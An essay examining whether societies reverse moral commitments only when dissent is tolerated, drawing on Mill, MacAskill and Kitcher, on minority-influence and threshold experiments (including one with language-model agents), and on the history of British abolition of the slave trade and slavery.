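# Tolerated Dissent as a Condition for Reversing Moral Commitments

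## What does the claim say?

Benjamin Lay was an eighteenth-century Quaker who attacked slave-keeping in print, and many of his contemporaries thought he was a crank. The philosopher William MacAskill presents him as the model of someone who acts on his moral convictions despite ridicule, in a passage of *What We Owe the Future* quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 2* (2022). Lay inspired Quaker abolitionism, and governments across the Americas later abolished slavery.

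Societies do sometimes reverse moral commitments on this scale. They have given up slavery, the criminalisation of homosexuality and the prohibition of alcohol, all of which once had the support of the law and many respectable people. According to one explanation, small groups of critics like Lay play a large part in such changes. They last through years of unpopularity and have the alternative ready when others come round to it.

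1. Every society holds some moral views that are wrong, and most of its members cannot see which ones.
2. A society gives up such a view only if some people already hold the alternative before it is popular.
3. People who hold an unpopular moral view survive as a group, and keep their case in working order, only if the majority or the government tolerates them.
4. So a society that stops tolerating them loses its means of correcting its moral errors.

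The conclusion follows, and nearly all the dispute is about the two "only if"s. A society might drop a commitment because outsiders forced it to. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill mention in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that many countries abolished slave trading and ownership under pressure from Britain, and such pressure could work on a country with hardly any critics of its own. Critics might also outlast their persecutors.

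### The terms

A *moral commitment* is a moral judgment that a society has adopted in its law, institutions or dominant opinion. A *reversal* replaces such a commitment with one that contradicts it, whether or not the change is an improvement. The United States had two reversals over alcohol, first when it introduced national prohibition and then when it repealed it, and anyone who thinks the repeal was right presumably thinks the ban was wrong. A neutral word is useful because people are poor judges of the changes that shaped them. Forethought's essay points out that the people who call the rise of modern Western values progress were themselves shaped by those values.

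A *dissenting minority* is a group of people who reject a commitment that most of their society, or its rulers, accept. Under a dictatorship, this "minority" may be most of the population. *Toleration* means leaving dissenters free to speak, meet and organise despite thinking they are wrong and being able to stop them. A town that doesn't care what its vegetarians think isn't tolerating them, and neither are police who would arrest dissenters but can't find them.

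People use "tolerated" loosely for three different situations. The law may protect dissenters, so that a court will stop an official who tries to close their meeting. The law may forbid the meeting, but nobody enforces the ban. Or the authorities may enforce it, and the dissenters meet in secret or move abroad.

In England in the 1850s, the law restricted dissent far more than officials usually did. In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill described the English law of the press as no freer than it had been under the Tudors, yet he saw little danger that anyone would use it against political discussion except in a moment of panic. Soon after he wrote this, the government began the press prosecutions of 1858. Mill added a footnote but left the text unchanged, partly because the government had not persisted with the prosecutions. Ordinary people could fare worse. In 1857,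 a Cornish court sentenced Thomas Pooley to twenty-one months in prison for offensive words about Christianity, some of which he had written on a gate, and the Crown pardoned him that December. An unenforced ban leaves dissenters room only while officials choose not to enforce it, and they can change their minds without a new law.

Even full legal freedom may do little to protect dissent if neighbours and employers punish it. Mill thought social stigma was a more effective penalty in England than the law, since losing other people's goodwill is as bad as going to prison for a man who depends on it for his living. Such intolerance, he wrote, "kills no one, roots out no opinions, but induces men to disguise them". Unpopular views persisted among small circles of studious people but had no influence beyond them.

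Dissent in hiding is a different case, because nobody has decided to leave it alone. If it counted as tolerated merely because the authorities failed to stamp it out, every critic who survives would be a tolerated critic, and the third line of the argument would be true by definition and of no interest. Exile is harder to classify, because an exile's own government persecutes him while a foreign one tolerates him. A reversal that exiles bring about therefore counts against the claim if the claim is about single countries, but supports it if the claim is about the world as a whole.

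Hiding a belief also doesn't always preserve it, because outward conformity can change what people believe. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Mormon polygamy. The Mormon Church treated plural marriage as a defining practice until the US federal government put heavy pressure on the Church. In 1890 its president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against the practice, and today most Mormons disapprove of polygamy.

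### The strict claim and the weaker ones

The strict claim is that no moral commitment is reversed unless dissent is tolerated. A single clear case of a commitment that was reversed while the authorities were suppressing its critics would refute this claim, and whether such a case exists is a historical question. The weaker claims are that tolerated dissent makes a reversal more likely, earlier, or less violent. No single case can refute these, since a reversal that happened under persecution might have happened sooner, or with fewer deaths, if critics had been tolerated. That makes the weaker claims more plausible but also harder to test. They are not trivial, though, because when a reversal is delayed by a generation, some people spend their whole lives under the commitment.

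One of the weaker claims can also be true while another is false. For example, a government that lets its critics talk may find it easy to ignore them for decades, while one that jails them may provoke a revolt that brings the change early but with bloodshed.

Mill is harder to place on this scale than his rhetoric suggests. He was answering Samuel Johnson, who held that persecution is an ordeal that truth always passes. Mill called this a pleasant falsehood. The Reformation, he wrote, broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and each time the authorities put it down. Later they rooted Protestantism out of Spain, Italy and Flanders. He thought Rome could have extirpated Christianity as well, and that the new religion spread because the persecutions were short and the intervals between them long. (Some of this is too quick. His list of the defeated includes the Vaudois, or Waldensians,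 and there are Waldensian churches in Italy today.)

But in the same passage Mill allows two ways for an opinion to overcome persecution. Persecution fails, he says, where the heretics are too strong a party, and a party can presumably grow strong without being tolerated. And a true opinion that persecutors have wiped out may come back, because over the ages somebody will generally rediscover it, until one rediscovery comes when favourable circumstances spare it for long enough to grow. On this account, nobody has to keep the alternative alive through the centuries. Unless it already has a strong party behind it, it needs a period without persecution near the end, which a weak or distracted government could provide as easily as a tolerant one. So Mill is fairly close to the strict claim about the last stage of a reversal, but quite far from it about the earlier stages.

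The comfort he takes in rediscovery also depends on there being a truth to rediscover. Someone who doubts that moral views are true or false in the way astronomical ones are has less reason to expect a lost moral view to return.

### Why a majority might need its critics

Mill's treatment of infallibility gives the best support for the first line of the argument, that people cannot see their own society's moral errors. He argues that silencing an opinion because one is sure it is false treats one's own certainty as absolute certainty. He then considers the objection that governments act on fallible judgment all the time. They levy taxes and fight wars, and nobody asks them to stop because they have sometimes levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, so why should forbidding pernicious opinions be different? Mill answers that presuming a view true because everybody has had the chance to refute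 it and nobody has is different from presuming it true in order to prevent its refutation, and that people have reason to trust an opinion enough to act on it only if they leave it open to attack.

Some defenders of censorship argue that society needs particular beliefs, without claiming to be certain that those beliefs are true. Mill thought this only shifted the problem from a belief's truth to its usefulness, which is just as open to dispute.

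Mill's most telling example is the emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered about the best and wisest man of his time. Marcus persecuted Christianity out of a sense of duty, because he believed it would dissolve society. He had every reason for suppressing it that a Victorian Christian had for suppressing atheism. Even readers who don't share Mill's view of Christianity can accept that goodness and intelligence offer little protection against this sort of mistake.

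It doesn't yet follow that anyone must hold the alternative view, since people could perhaps learn from experience that they were wrong. Mill denies that experience is enough, because few facts can "tell their own story" and somebody has to explain what they mean. This seems right about slavery at least, since slave-owners saw the facts every day and generally did not conclude that they were wrong.

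The critic need not be right about very much. Mill thought that conflicting opinions usually share the truth between them. His example is Rousseau, whose attacks on civilisation contained more error than the received opinions of the eighteenth century but also supplied the truths those opinions lacked. The philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen make a related argument in a draft paper described in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), a post on Eric Schwitzgebel's blog. They think a society benefits when some of its members explore unusual moral visions, most of them mistaken, because a few may turn out to be real advances. Unlike Mill's argument, theirs does not depend on finding some truth in the mistaken views. On either account, tolerating only the promising dissenters defeats the purpose, because the majority cannot tell in advance which those are. Schwitzgebel's summary does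 add that Nazis are not welcome, so someone still has to decide where tolerance ends.

Mill has another argument for free discussion that people often group with these, but it supports a different conclusion. He thinks that even a majority that is entirely right needs opponents who believe what they say, because people who never hear a view contested forget the grounds for it and in time even what it means. This is a reason to tolerate dissent, but it doesn't depend on dissent helping to reverse commitments. If anything, a society that silenced its critics might find its commitments easier to overturn once some discussion got through, since Mill remarks that beliefs held in this unthinking way tend to collapse at the first semblance of an argument.

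### Whose complaint it is

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher at Columbia University, tends to describe dissenters as people with a grievance, whereas Mill typically describes them as thinkers with an opinion. In *Naturalising Kant*, Kitcher (2022) argues that moral inquiry begins when people complain about part of the prevailing code. A society cannot hear every complaint at once, so it ranks them by urgency. It then asks whether the complainants have good grounds and, if they do, looks for a remedy. The discussion should include every perspective found among the people the issue affects, and it should rely on well-supported information, never on disputed premises. Participants should try to see the issue from one another's point of view and look for an outcome they can all tolerate.

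Kitcher drew this method from three histories: the abolition of slavery in the New World, the widening of opportunities for women, and the acceptance of same-sex love. In all three he finds a habit of not listening to certain kinds of people. William James trusted "the cries of the wounded" to save moral philosophers from error. Kitcher thinks this too optimistic, because the cries often went unheard and some of the wounded did not cry. Many women, for example, accepted that their place was in the home, so defenders of the existing order could point to them and dismiss the few who campaigned as unnatural.

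Leaving people free to speak achieves little if nobody listens, so toleration can hardly be enough to reverse a moral commitment, though it may still be necessary. Dissenters may also be a minority even among the people who suffer the wrong, so their small number is poor evidence that they are wrong.

Some victims cannot complain. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention chickens, of which humans slaughter about 200 million a day, and digital minds whose makers might design them never to object to servitude. Dissent on their behalf has to come from third parties. Lay was a third party to slavery, although enslaved people also protested and rebelled themselves.

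Kitcher's position fits the weaker claims better than the strict one. He thinks past progress was highly contingent (how far this holds for abolition is disputed), and he wants to make progress more reliable and less bloody. In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, the philosopher Julia Hermann reports his view that these changes were slower and less steady than they had to be, with the acceptance of same-sex relationships a partial exception because it came fast. Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, sees a tension between including everybody in the conversation and requiring participants to be virtuous. A discussion open only to patient and sympathetic listeners might well have excluded Benjamin Lay.

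### Keeping the question open

MacAskill worries that society may lose the chance to correct its mistakes. He compares society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which then sets. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) identifies "early plasticity, later rigidity" as the historical pattern he relies on. *Lock-in* is the rigid state, in which one set of values has become dominant and is very hard to change. Mill took consolation in the thought that a suppressed truth could be rediscovered in a later age, but this only helps if the rediscovered view could still win, and lock-in might prevent that.

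MacAskill's remedy is a society that keeps exploring moral views. In passages quoted in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he favours political experiments, cultural diversity and certain forms of free speech. His ideal there is a "long reflection", a stable period of perhaps many centuries in which people would argue about the good life before doing anything irreversible. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses the word *viatopia* for a state of the world from which society can steer towards a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks many moral points of view would plausibly flourish in it. He argues that people today have almost no idea what the best future looks like, so they should not commit themselves to one, which is close to Mill's reasoning on infallibility.

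In the Overcoming Bias post, the economist Robin Hanson agrees with MacAskill about experiments but disagrees about the rest. He argues that a power strong enough to stop the world from changing during a long reflection, or to stop some cultures from outcompeting others, could also stop values from changing. He guesses that values would converge faster under such a power than under open competition. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", that some institutions have to be locked in to prevent something worse, but acknowledging it doesn't remove the danger. Hanson seems to have the stronger argument on this point.

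Hanson also doubts that deliberation has done much to change values so far, and MacAskill partly concedes this. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill called the influence of good moral arguments on what people believe "a weak force, unfortunately". If so, defenders of the claim about dissent have to show that critics do more than argue.

Schliesser (2023) raises a different objection in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*. MacAskill wants the future to be open-minded and morally exploratory, but Schliesser replies that a society with deep moral disagreement must also tolerate closed-minded people who oppose moral exploration. That surely follows if toleration means leaving alone people one thinks are wrong. Lay, for example, does not seem to have been open-minded about slavery.

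AI might weaken dissent in two ways. If many people take moral advice from general AI systems that give much the same answers, fewer people may ever arrive at a view that the majority rejects. And if governments use AI to watch what people read and whom they meet, dissenters may lose the privacy that lets them find one another and organise.

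## How can a minority that keeps losing bring about a later reversal?

The loss of unpopular critics matters only if they do something useful while they are failing, and it isn't obvious that they do. A group that campaigns for forty years without changing a law looks much like one that has failed for good, and when the law does change, there is usually a larger cause to credit, such as a war or a new generation of voters. Still, researchers in several fields have described ways the losers could affect the outcome. Critics can keep a movement going until conditions improve and have a proposal ready by then. They can also make it easier for other people to disagree, and sometimes they set off a rapid change among people who already disagreed in private.

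### Surviving the bad decades

American women won the vote in 1920, and feminism became a mass movement again in the late 1960s. In between, it seemed to have disappeared. After the Second World War, the press denounced feminism and discredited the women who still argued for equality. In a 1989 article on these years, the sociologist Verta Taylor concluded that the movement had gone into *abeyance*, meaning that a few committed activists kept it going in a hostile climate until a new wave could begin. An organisation that does this is called an "abeyance structure". Johsua's *Abeyance structure* traces the notion to Taylor's article.

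Her main example was the National Woman's Party, which Alice Paul had led during the suffrage campaign. The party had sought an Equal Rights Amendment to the Constitution since 1923. By the 1950s it was small and ageing, and its leaders ran it from the top and brought in few newcomers. Many members had belonged since the suffrage years and put the cause ahead of careers and comfort. Some lived at the party's headquarters near the Capitol, among friends who took feminism for granted when almost nobody else did. These friendships helped keep members going when they had so few victories.

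When other women began to organise in the 1960s, the party could offer them contacts, lobbying experience and a ready-made demand, the Equal Rights Amendment. The National Organization for Women, founded in 1966, took up the amendment the following year. But the party's habits had left it with mostly white, well-off members and few allies in the labour and civil rights movements. A group that is good at surviving a hostile period may be bad at winning over a majority, in which case others have to do it.

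Taylor's study is stronger evidence that such a group can survive than that its survival brought about the later revival. She chose a movement that revived. Someone studying the forgotten causes of the 1950s would presumably find many small, devoted groups that ended when their members died. The new feminism also drew on women's growing employment and on young activists from the civil rights and student movements, who had little to do with the National Woman's Party. It might well have arisen without the party, though perhaps later and with fewer allies in Congress.

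It is also hard to tell at the time whether a movement is in abeyance or dying. Kaftan (2020) applied Taylor's theory to the Turkish women's movement and concluded that nobody can predict when its current period of abeyance will end.

The law protected the National Woman's Party throughout. The party faced ridicule and neglect, which Mill would have counted as penalties, but the police did not close its headquarters. Its history fits the claim that toleration helps dissenters survive, but does not show what they would have done without toleration.

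### Having a proposal ready

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transport in Washington in the late 1970s. He found that problems, proposals and politics developed largely independently of one another. Specialists worked on their favourite ideas for years whether or not anybody in power was interested. Occasionally a crisis or an election opened what he called a *policy window*, a short period in which politicians wanted something to enact. By then it was too late to start working out a proposal, so people who already had one had the advantage.

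In Kingdon's account, advocates often have the solution first and attach it to whatever problem comes along. Supporters of urban mass transit presented nearly the same proposal as a solution to traffic congestion, then to pollution, and then to the energy shortage.

In February 1964, the small National Woman's Party made use of a debate that other people had started for other reasons. The House of Representatives was debating a civil rights bill that banned racial discrimination in employment. After lobbying by party members, Howard Smith, a segregationist from Virginia who also supported the Equal Rights Amendment, moved to add sex to the forbidden grounds. Historians still disagree about whether Smith wanted to help women or defeat the bill. The House accepted his amendment, Congress passed the bill, and much of the sex discrimination that American employers had practised openly became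 illegal.

Kingdon's evidence only partly fits moral reversals. He studied policy specialists, who drop proposals that seem unworkable or offend their shared values, and a demand to abandon a moral commitment offends shared values almost by definition. But he also describes a long "softening up", in which advocates repeat an idea until it stops sounding strange, and moral dissenters presumably need a lot of this. A society can also borrow a proposal worked out abroad. So somebody has to have the alternative ready, but it need not be a tolerated group in the same country.

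### The effect of one ally

Dissenters can also affect people who have never joined anything, merely by disagreeing aloud. Solomon Asch described experiments on this in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). He seated seven to nine male students in a classroom and asked each to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Only one, who answered near the end, was a real subject. The others were confederates who all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. Without group pressure, people make mistakes on this task less than 1 per cent of the time. Under pressure from the confederates, 123 subjects gave the majority's wrong answer in 36.8 per cent of their choices. About a quarter of the subjects never gave in, while some went along nearly every time.

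Asch then varied the size and unanimity of the majority. Subjects erred 3.6 per cent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three, but fifteen opponents misled them no more often than three. Unanimity mattered much more than size. When one partner gave the right answers, subjects erred only a quarter as often.

The partner didn't even have to be right. In one version, the majority chose a moderately wrong line and a lone dissenter chose a worse one. The subjects' errors fell to 9 per cent. Asch's result adds to the reasons for tolerating mistaken critics, since even one who is simply wrong may free other people to say what they see. (His subjects took the dissenter to be sincere, so it doesn't follow that an appointed devil's advocate would do as well.)

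The ally also had to stay loyal. In another version, he answered correctly for six trials, during which 18 of 27 subjects resisted the majority completely. Then he joined the majority, and the subjects' errors became about as frequent as if they had never had an ally. Errors rose less when he instead left the room for an appointment with the dean. If anything like this holds in politics, a government that wants to discourage dissent gains more when a critic publicly recants than when he leaves.

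Many of the people who gave in were not persuaded. Cognition and Culture's *On conformism among social psychologists* quotes a 1965 review of Asch's interviews, which reported that real changes in perception were extremely rare and that many subjects had agreed aloud while certain the group was wrong. In *Group Size and Conformity*, a meta-analysis of 125 experiments of this type, Bond argues that the wish to fit in probably influences people more when they answer publicly and face to face with the majority. Asch's ally, then, mostly helped people report a judgment they had already made. This limits what we can learn from the experiment about moral commitments, because someone who sincerely approves of slavery has no suppressed objection for an ally to bring out.

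### Changing a majority's mind

Serge Moscovici, a social psychologist in Paris, thought minorities could do more than embolden people who already agreed with them. In 1969 he, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux reversed Asch's design by making the confederates the minority. Four real subjects and two confederates looked at blue slides and named the colour of each. In one condition the confederates called every slide green. In the other they were inconsistent, calling 24 of the 36 slides green and 12 blue.

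The teaching summary *Moscovici et al 1969*, which puts the total number of participants at 172, reports that "green" made up 8.42 per cent of the answers with a consistent minority and 1.25 per cent with an inconsistent one. The difference is large, but 8.42 per cent is only about three slides in 36, so even the consistent minority never came close to winning. A 1974 study by Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki, also covered in Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology*, suggests that consistency may not be enough.

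Moscovici was more interested in what the subjects did next, in what they thought was a separate experiment. Each of them, alone, named the colours of disks ranging from blue to green. Those who had heard the consistent minority called more of the disks green than people usually do, and the effect was stronger among those who had never said "green" in the group. If this result held up, it would mean that critics can change people who give no sign of it at the time.

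But Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, admit that the disk test was not entirely convincing, because the subjects might have got used to the word. They therefore tried a test that the word could not affect. After staring at a colour, people see its complement on a white screen, which is yellow-orange after blue and red-purple after green. Forty-six women students watched blue slides with a confederate who always said "green". Some had read beforehand that 81.8 per cent of people saw green, others that only 18.2 per cent did, and a control group had read nothing and answered in private. Hardly anyone in the first two groups said "green". Yet among subjects who believed the confederate held a minority view, the reported afterimages shifted towards red-purple, most clearly once she had left the room. The subjects generally denied that she had influenced them.

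Moscovici and Personnaz explain this by what people pay attention to. People who disagree with a majority wonder why they differ from everyone else, while people who keep hearing an odd view from a confident minority eventually look again at the thing itself to find out what the minority sees in it. This would explain why societies often adopt their critics' opinions without giving them credit. The evidence is thin, though, with 18 people in each of the two main conditions, and Moscovici and Personnaz themselves called the phenomenon more suggestive than firmly established.

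### When people hide what they think

Many of Asch's subjects said in public what they did not believe in private. The economist Timur Kuran calls this *preference falsification*, and in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) he argues that whole societies do it. People who dislike a commitment weigh the relief of speaking honestly against the penalties, which shrink as more people speak out. Opposition can therefore be widespread without even the opponents knowing, because each sees only the others' apparent support. Kuran used the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everybody.

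If Kuran is right, a dissenting minority can sometimes bring about a reversal without converting anyone, by showing people who already privately agree that they are not alone. Outward conformity can also become real belief, as with Mormon polygamy. Kuran thinks one reason is that the next generation may never hear the case against a commitment that nobody criticises in public. Open critics prevent this by keeping the arguments in circulation.

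Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how much a collective outcome can depend on a single person. A person's *threshold* is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square who might start a riot, though he meant the model to cover strikes, votes and any other choice between two options. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which leads the person with threshold 1 to join, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

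If the person with threshold 0 goes home, nobody acts, even though the other 99 have the same wishes and courage as before. The person with threshold 1 is waiting for somebody to go first, the person with threshold 2 is waiting for two people, and so on.

In Granovetter's notation, *r*(*t*) is the proportion of the crowd that has joined by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the proportion whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

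*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

because the people who have joined at the next step are exactly those whose thresholds the present number has met. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the crowd without its instigator, *F*(0) = 0, so it stops before it starts.

Granovetter himself made an even smaller change to the crowd, replacing the person with threshold 1 by a second person with threshold 2. The instigator still breaks his window, but everyone else looks on. He remarks that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and this one as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical. It is therefore risky to infer from a society's silence that its members support its moral commitments.

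The model better supports the claim that reversals need dissenters than the claim that those dissenters must be tolerated. A person with threshold 0 acts even when nobody else does, so he is the least likely to wait for a tolerant government. Toleration matters more for people with slightly higher thresholds. Heavier penalties raise their thresholds further, and if the government arrests the first critic quickly enough, they may never see him.

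The ladder of 100 thresholds is fragile. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 formed at random in a city where each threshold from 0 to 99 per cent was equally common. He calculated that about 37 per cent of the crowds would contain no instigator and another 14 per cent would contain one instigator but nobody with the next threshold, so more than half would produce at most one rioter. When he allowed people to give more weight to their friends than to strangers, the full riot usually shrank to a single rioter.

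Sudden jumps also occur without the ladder. Granovetter tried a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds with an average of 25. As he increased the spread, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2.

Real people are also less rigid than the ones in the square. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome depend less on exactly who is present. Somebody who would normally wait for two others sometimes acts after one, so a single missing dissenter seldom stops the cascade. A society with hardly anyone willing to go early would still struggle to start one. Macy and Evtushenko also examined cases in which collective action succeeds although the group has little interest in it, so a cascade does not prove that most people wanted the change.

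In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler tested a threshold model in a large laboratory study. Participants' preferences moved gradually away from an established norm, and each person had to weigh the benefit of abandoning it against the penalty for not conforming. In 96 per cent of cases, the model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the norm. Harmful norms often persisted, even when participants set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high.

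Nobody can measure thresholds in advance outside a laboratory, so there is a risk of inferring them afterwards from whatever happened. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, criticised the use of such models to explain the Arab Spring, for which they had become one of the main explanations. Another gap, which Granovetter acknowledged, is that his model starts from people's preferences without explaining how they formed. A group like the National Woman's Party, or a minority of the kind Moscovici studied, would do much of its work while those preferences were forming.

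### How large the minority has to be

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tried to measure how many committed people it takes to overturn an established convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed them a picture of a face, and both typed a name for it. Each pair earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used the same alternative name, whatever their partners did.

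In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, an average of only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the five where they made up 25 per cent or more, a majority adopted the new name every time. Groups with 25 to 27 per cent reached between 72 and 100 per cent adoption. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and only the one with the extra confederate adopted the new name.

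Centola and colleagues warn that the 25 per cent figure is not universal. It depends partly on how much of the past people take into account, and in their model smaller minorities can succeed when people have short memories.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game among AI agents, all copies of the same language model. Each agent saw a record of its last few rounds and chose between the letters Q and M. Populations that started with no history settled on M more often than Q. The researchers therefore started some populations with everyone using M and others with everyone using Q, added agents that always chose the other letter, and counted how many it took to convert the rest.

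| Language model | Agents in population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The committed minority needed to overturn a convention ranged from zero to two-thirds of the population, depending on the model and on which letter the agents already used. The Llama-3.1 agents drifted from Q to M without any committed minority, so a convention, at least, can collapse without dissenters. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and Ashery and colleagues did not mix different models in one population, so the exact numbers matter less than the range.

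Neither experiment involved anything that people would suffer for. The participants had no reason to think one name for a face better than another, and changing it cost them at most a little money. They had similarly little at stake in naming the colour of a slide. People who give up a moral commitment may have to admit that they have done wrong, and slave-owners also stood to lose much of their wealth. Centola and colleagues recognise that emotional attachment could strengthen resistance. When they gave their simulated agents a bias towards the established convention, the minority needed to overturn it was only slightly larger, but a mild bias towards a familiar name is a poor model of attachment to a religious conviction or a livelihood.

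The experimenters also ensured that the minority was tolerated. Nobody could expel the confederates, punish them or refuse to be paired with them, and the confederates never gave up. A real majority can do all of these things to its critics, and real critics sometimes give up. The experiments therefore measure the influence of a minority that has already survived and still has access to everyone else.

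Outside the laboratory, the size of minority that can bring about change varies widely. Ashery and colleagues cite research on women in corporate leadership that puts the critical share at 30 to 40 per cent, and other work in which minorities as small as 0.3 per cent set off substantial linguistic and social changes. The figures may differ partly because researchers count different people, since a movement has far fewer full-time activists than sympathisers.

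## Did abolishing slavery depend on tolerated critics?

On 22 May 1787, twelve men met at a London printer's shop and formed a committee to end Britain's slave trade. Nine were Quakers, a small Protestant sect with no votes in Parliament. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833. British abolition should support the claim about tolerated dissent better than any other reversal, but during the same years, enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves without anyone's permission, and the American South rid itself of antislavery societies that had once outnumbered the North's.

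### Dissenters among dissenters

The English authorities imprisoned thousands of Quakers after 1660, and several hundred died in prison. The Toleration Act of 1689 let Quakers worship openly, and in Pennsylvania, which William Penn founded in 1681, they ran the government. The sect had already survived without toleration, but toleration gave its members a century to make money, print books and write to one another across the Atlantic. The campaign against the slave trade later drew on all three.

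Many American Quakers owned slaves. In 1688 four settlers at Germantown, near Philadelphia, wrote a protest against slavery. Quaker meetings passed it up to higher meetings until the highest declined to judge it. Benjamin Lay harangued the Philadelphia Quakers about slavery throughout his 27 years in Pennsylvania, according to a passage by MacAskill in *Celebrating Benjamin Lay (died on this day 265 years ago)*. In 1738 he ran a sword through a hollowed-out book that held a bladder of red juice, spattering the people sitting near him. The Quakers disowned him and announced that they had not approved his writings.

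The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Quakers could not silence their dissenters as other churches could, because they had no priesthood and anyone could speak at a meeting. That seems a little generous, given that the Quakers stopped tolerating Lay. But they couldn't jail him or keep him from a printer, and the colony still tolerated him. Benjamin Franklin printed Lay's book, though he left his own name off it, and Lay continued to live near Philadelphia and annoy people.

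John Woolman, a New Jersey tailor, and Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia schoolteacher, used gentler methods. In 1758 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting agreed that Quakers who bought or sold slaves could not take part in its business, and sent Woolman and others to talk to slaveholders at home. By 1776 it was disowning members who refused to free their slaves. Brown thinks this had a good deal to do with the Quakers' fear that they had grown worldly. Giving up slaves was a way to recover what made them different.

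In Barbados, the same religion produced no such movement. The island had many Quakers in the late seventeenth century, and Brown says that some of them objected to slaveholding, but others soon silenced them. Pennsylvanians could imagine doing without slaves, whereas the economy of Barbados depended on them. The comparison is useful because the religion is the same, but it cannot separate the effects of suppression and economic interest, since the Barbadian critics faced more suppression and their neighbours also had far more to lose.

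Benezet turned the Quakers' private rule into a public cause. He sent pamphlets all over the colonies and England, and when American colonists began to claim natural rights against Parliament, he asked about the natural rights of their slaves. The dispute with Britain also helped him by making slavery something people could be blamed for. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown describes American patriots blaming British merchants for slavery while the British blamed American planters, though hardly any of them meant to abolish it.

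In 1785 a Cambridge student named Thomas Clarkson entered a Latin essay competition on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. He knew little about the subject and learned much of what he wrote from one of Benezet's books. After winning, he realised that he believed what he had argued. Clarkson became the campaign's chief organiser, and Brown considers him its most important figure in England. His case is a clear example of critics keeping an argument available to someone they had never met.

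The tolerated Quakers in London were slower to help. Some were rich and well connected, and when the Americans asked them to lobby Parliament, they at first refused to draw attention to themselves. Toleration that a government can withdraw may make people cautious. The London Quakers changed their minds after the American war, and in 1783 they petitioned Parliament, regretting that a Christian nation treated Africans so cruelly (Forgotten Victorians, *Quaker Petition to Parliament for the abolition of the slave trade 1783*). Four years later, they made up most of the London committee.

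### Petitions and votes

The committee set out to collect signatures. In *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, Wyman-McCarthy (2023) writes that nobody could have predicted how quickly the movement would spread. Manchester sent a petition with 10,639 names, more than a fifth of its population according to Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament*. Clarkson travelled over 35,000 miles around Britain, according to It Wisnae Us' *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade*, but the Commons still rejected abolition in 1791 by 163 votes to 88.

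In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade, 185 of them from Scotland, by the National Library of Scotland's count. Estimates of the signatures range from 350,000, in New Internationalist's *Anti-slavery pioneers* (2007), to about 400,000. The Commons voted to end the trade, but only gradually. Henry Dundas, the home secretary, had proposed this compromise, and Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, calls him a "great delayer". The House of Lords then blocked the measure.

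Britain went to war with revolutionary France in 1793, and the government began to prosecute radicals and restrict public meetings. Abolitionism remained legal, but the campaign suffered from the government's fear of other political movements. Popular petitions could now frighten ministers, especially petitions from working people in towns like Sheffield. The London committee hardly met between 1797 and 1804.

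The abolition campaign recovered after William Pitt, the prime minister, died in January 1806 and a short-lived government took office that included several longtime supporters of abolition. More than 2,000 people in Manchester signed a petition supporting its first bill, which restricted the slave trade with foreign countries, according to UK Parliament's *Key dates*. Parliament abolished the British trade altogether in March 1807.

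The second stage was similar. Campaigners had expected slavery to die out once the supply of captives stopped, but it didn't. From 1823 they organised against slavery itself, at first asking for gradual change. The Reform Act of 1832 then gave more people the vote and removed many of the seats that had protected the planters. In 1833 Parliament received about 5,000 petitions, with well over a million signatures by the usual estimates. It passed the abolition act that August, paid slaveholders £20 million, and made most of the freed people work on as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838.

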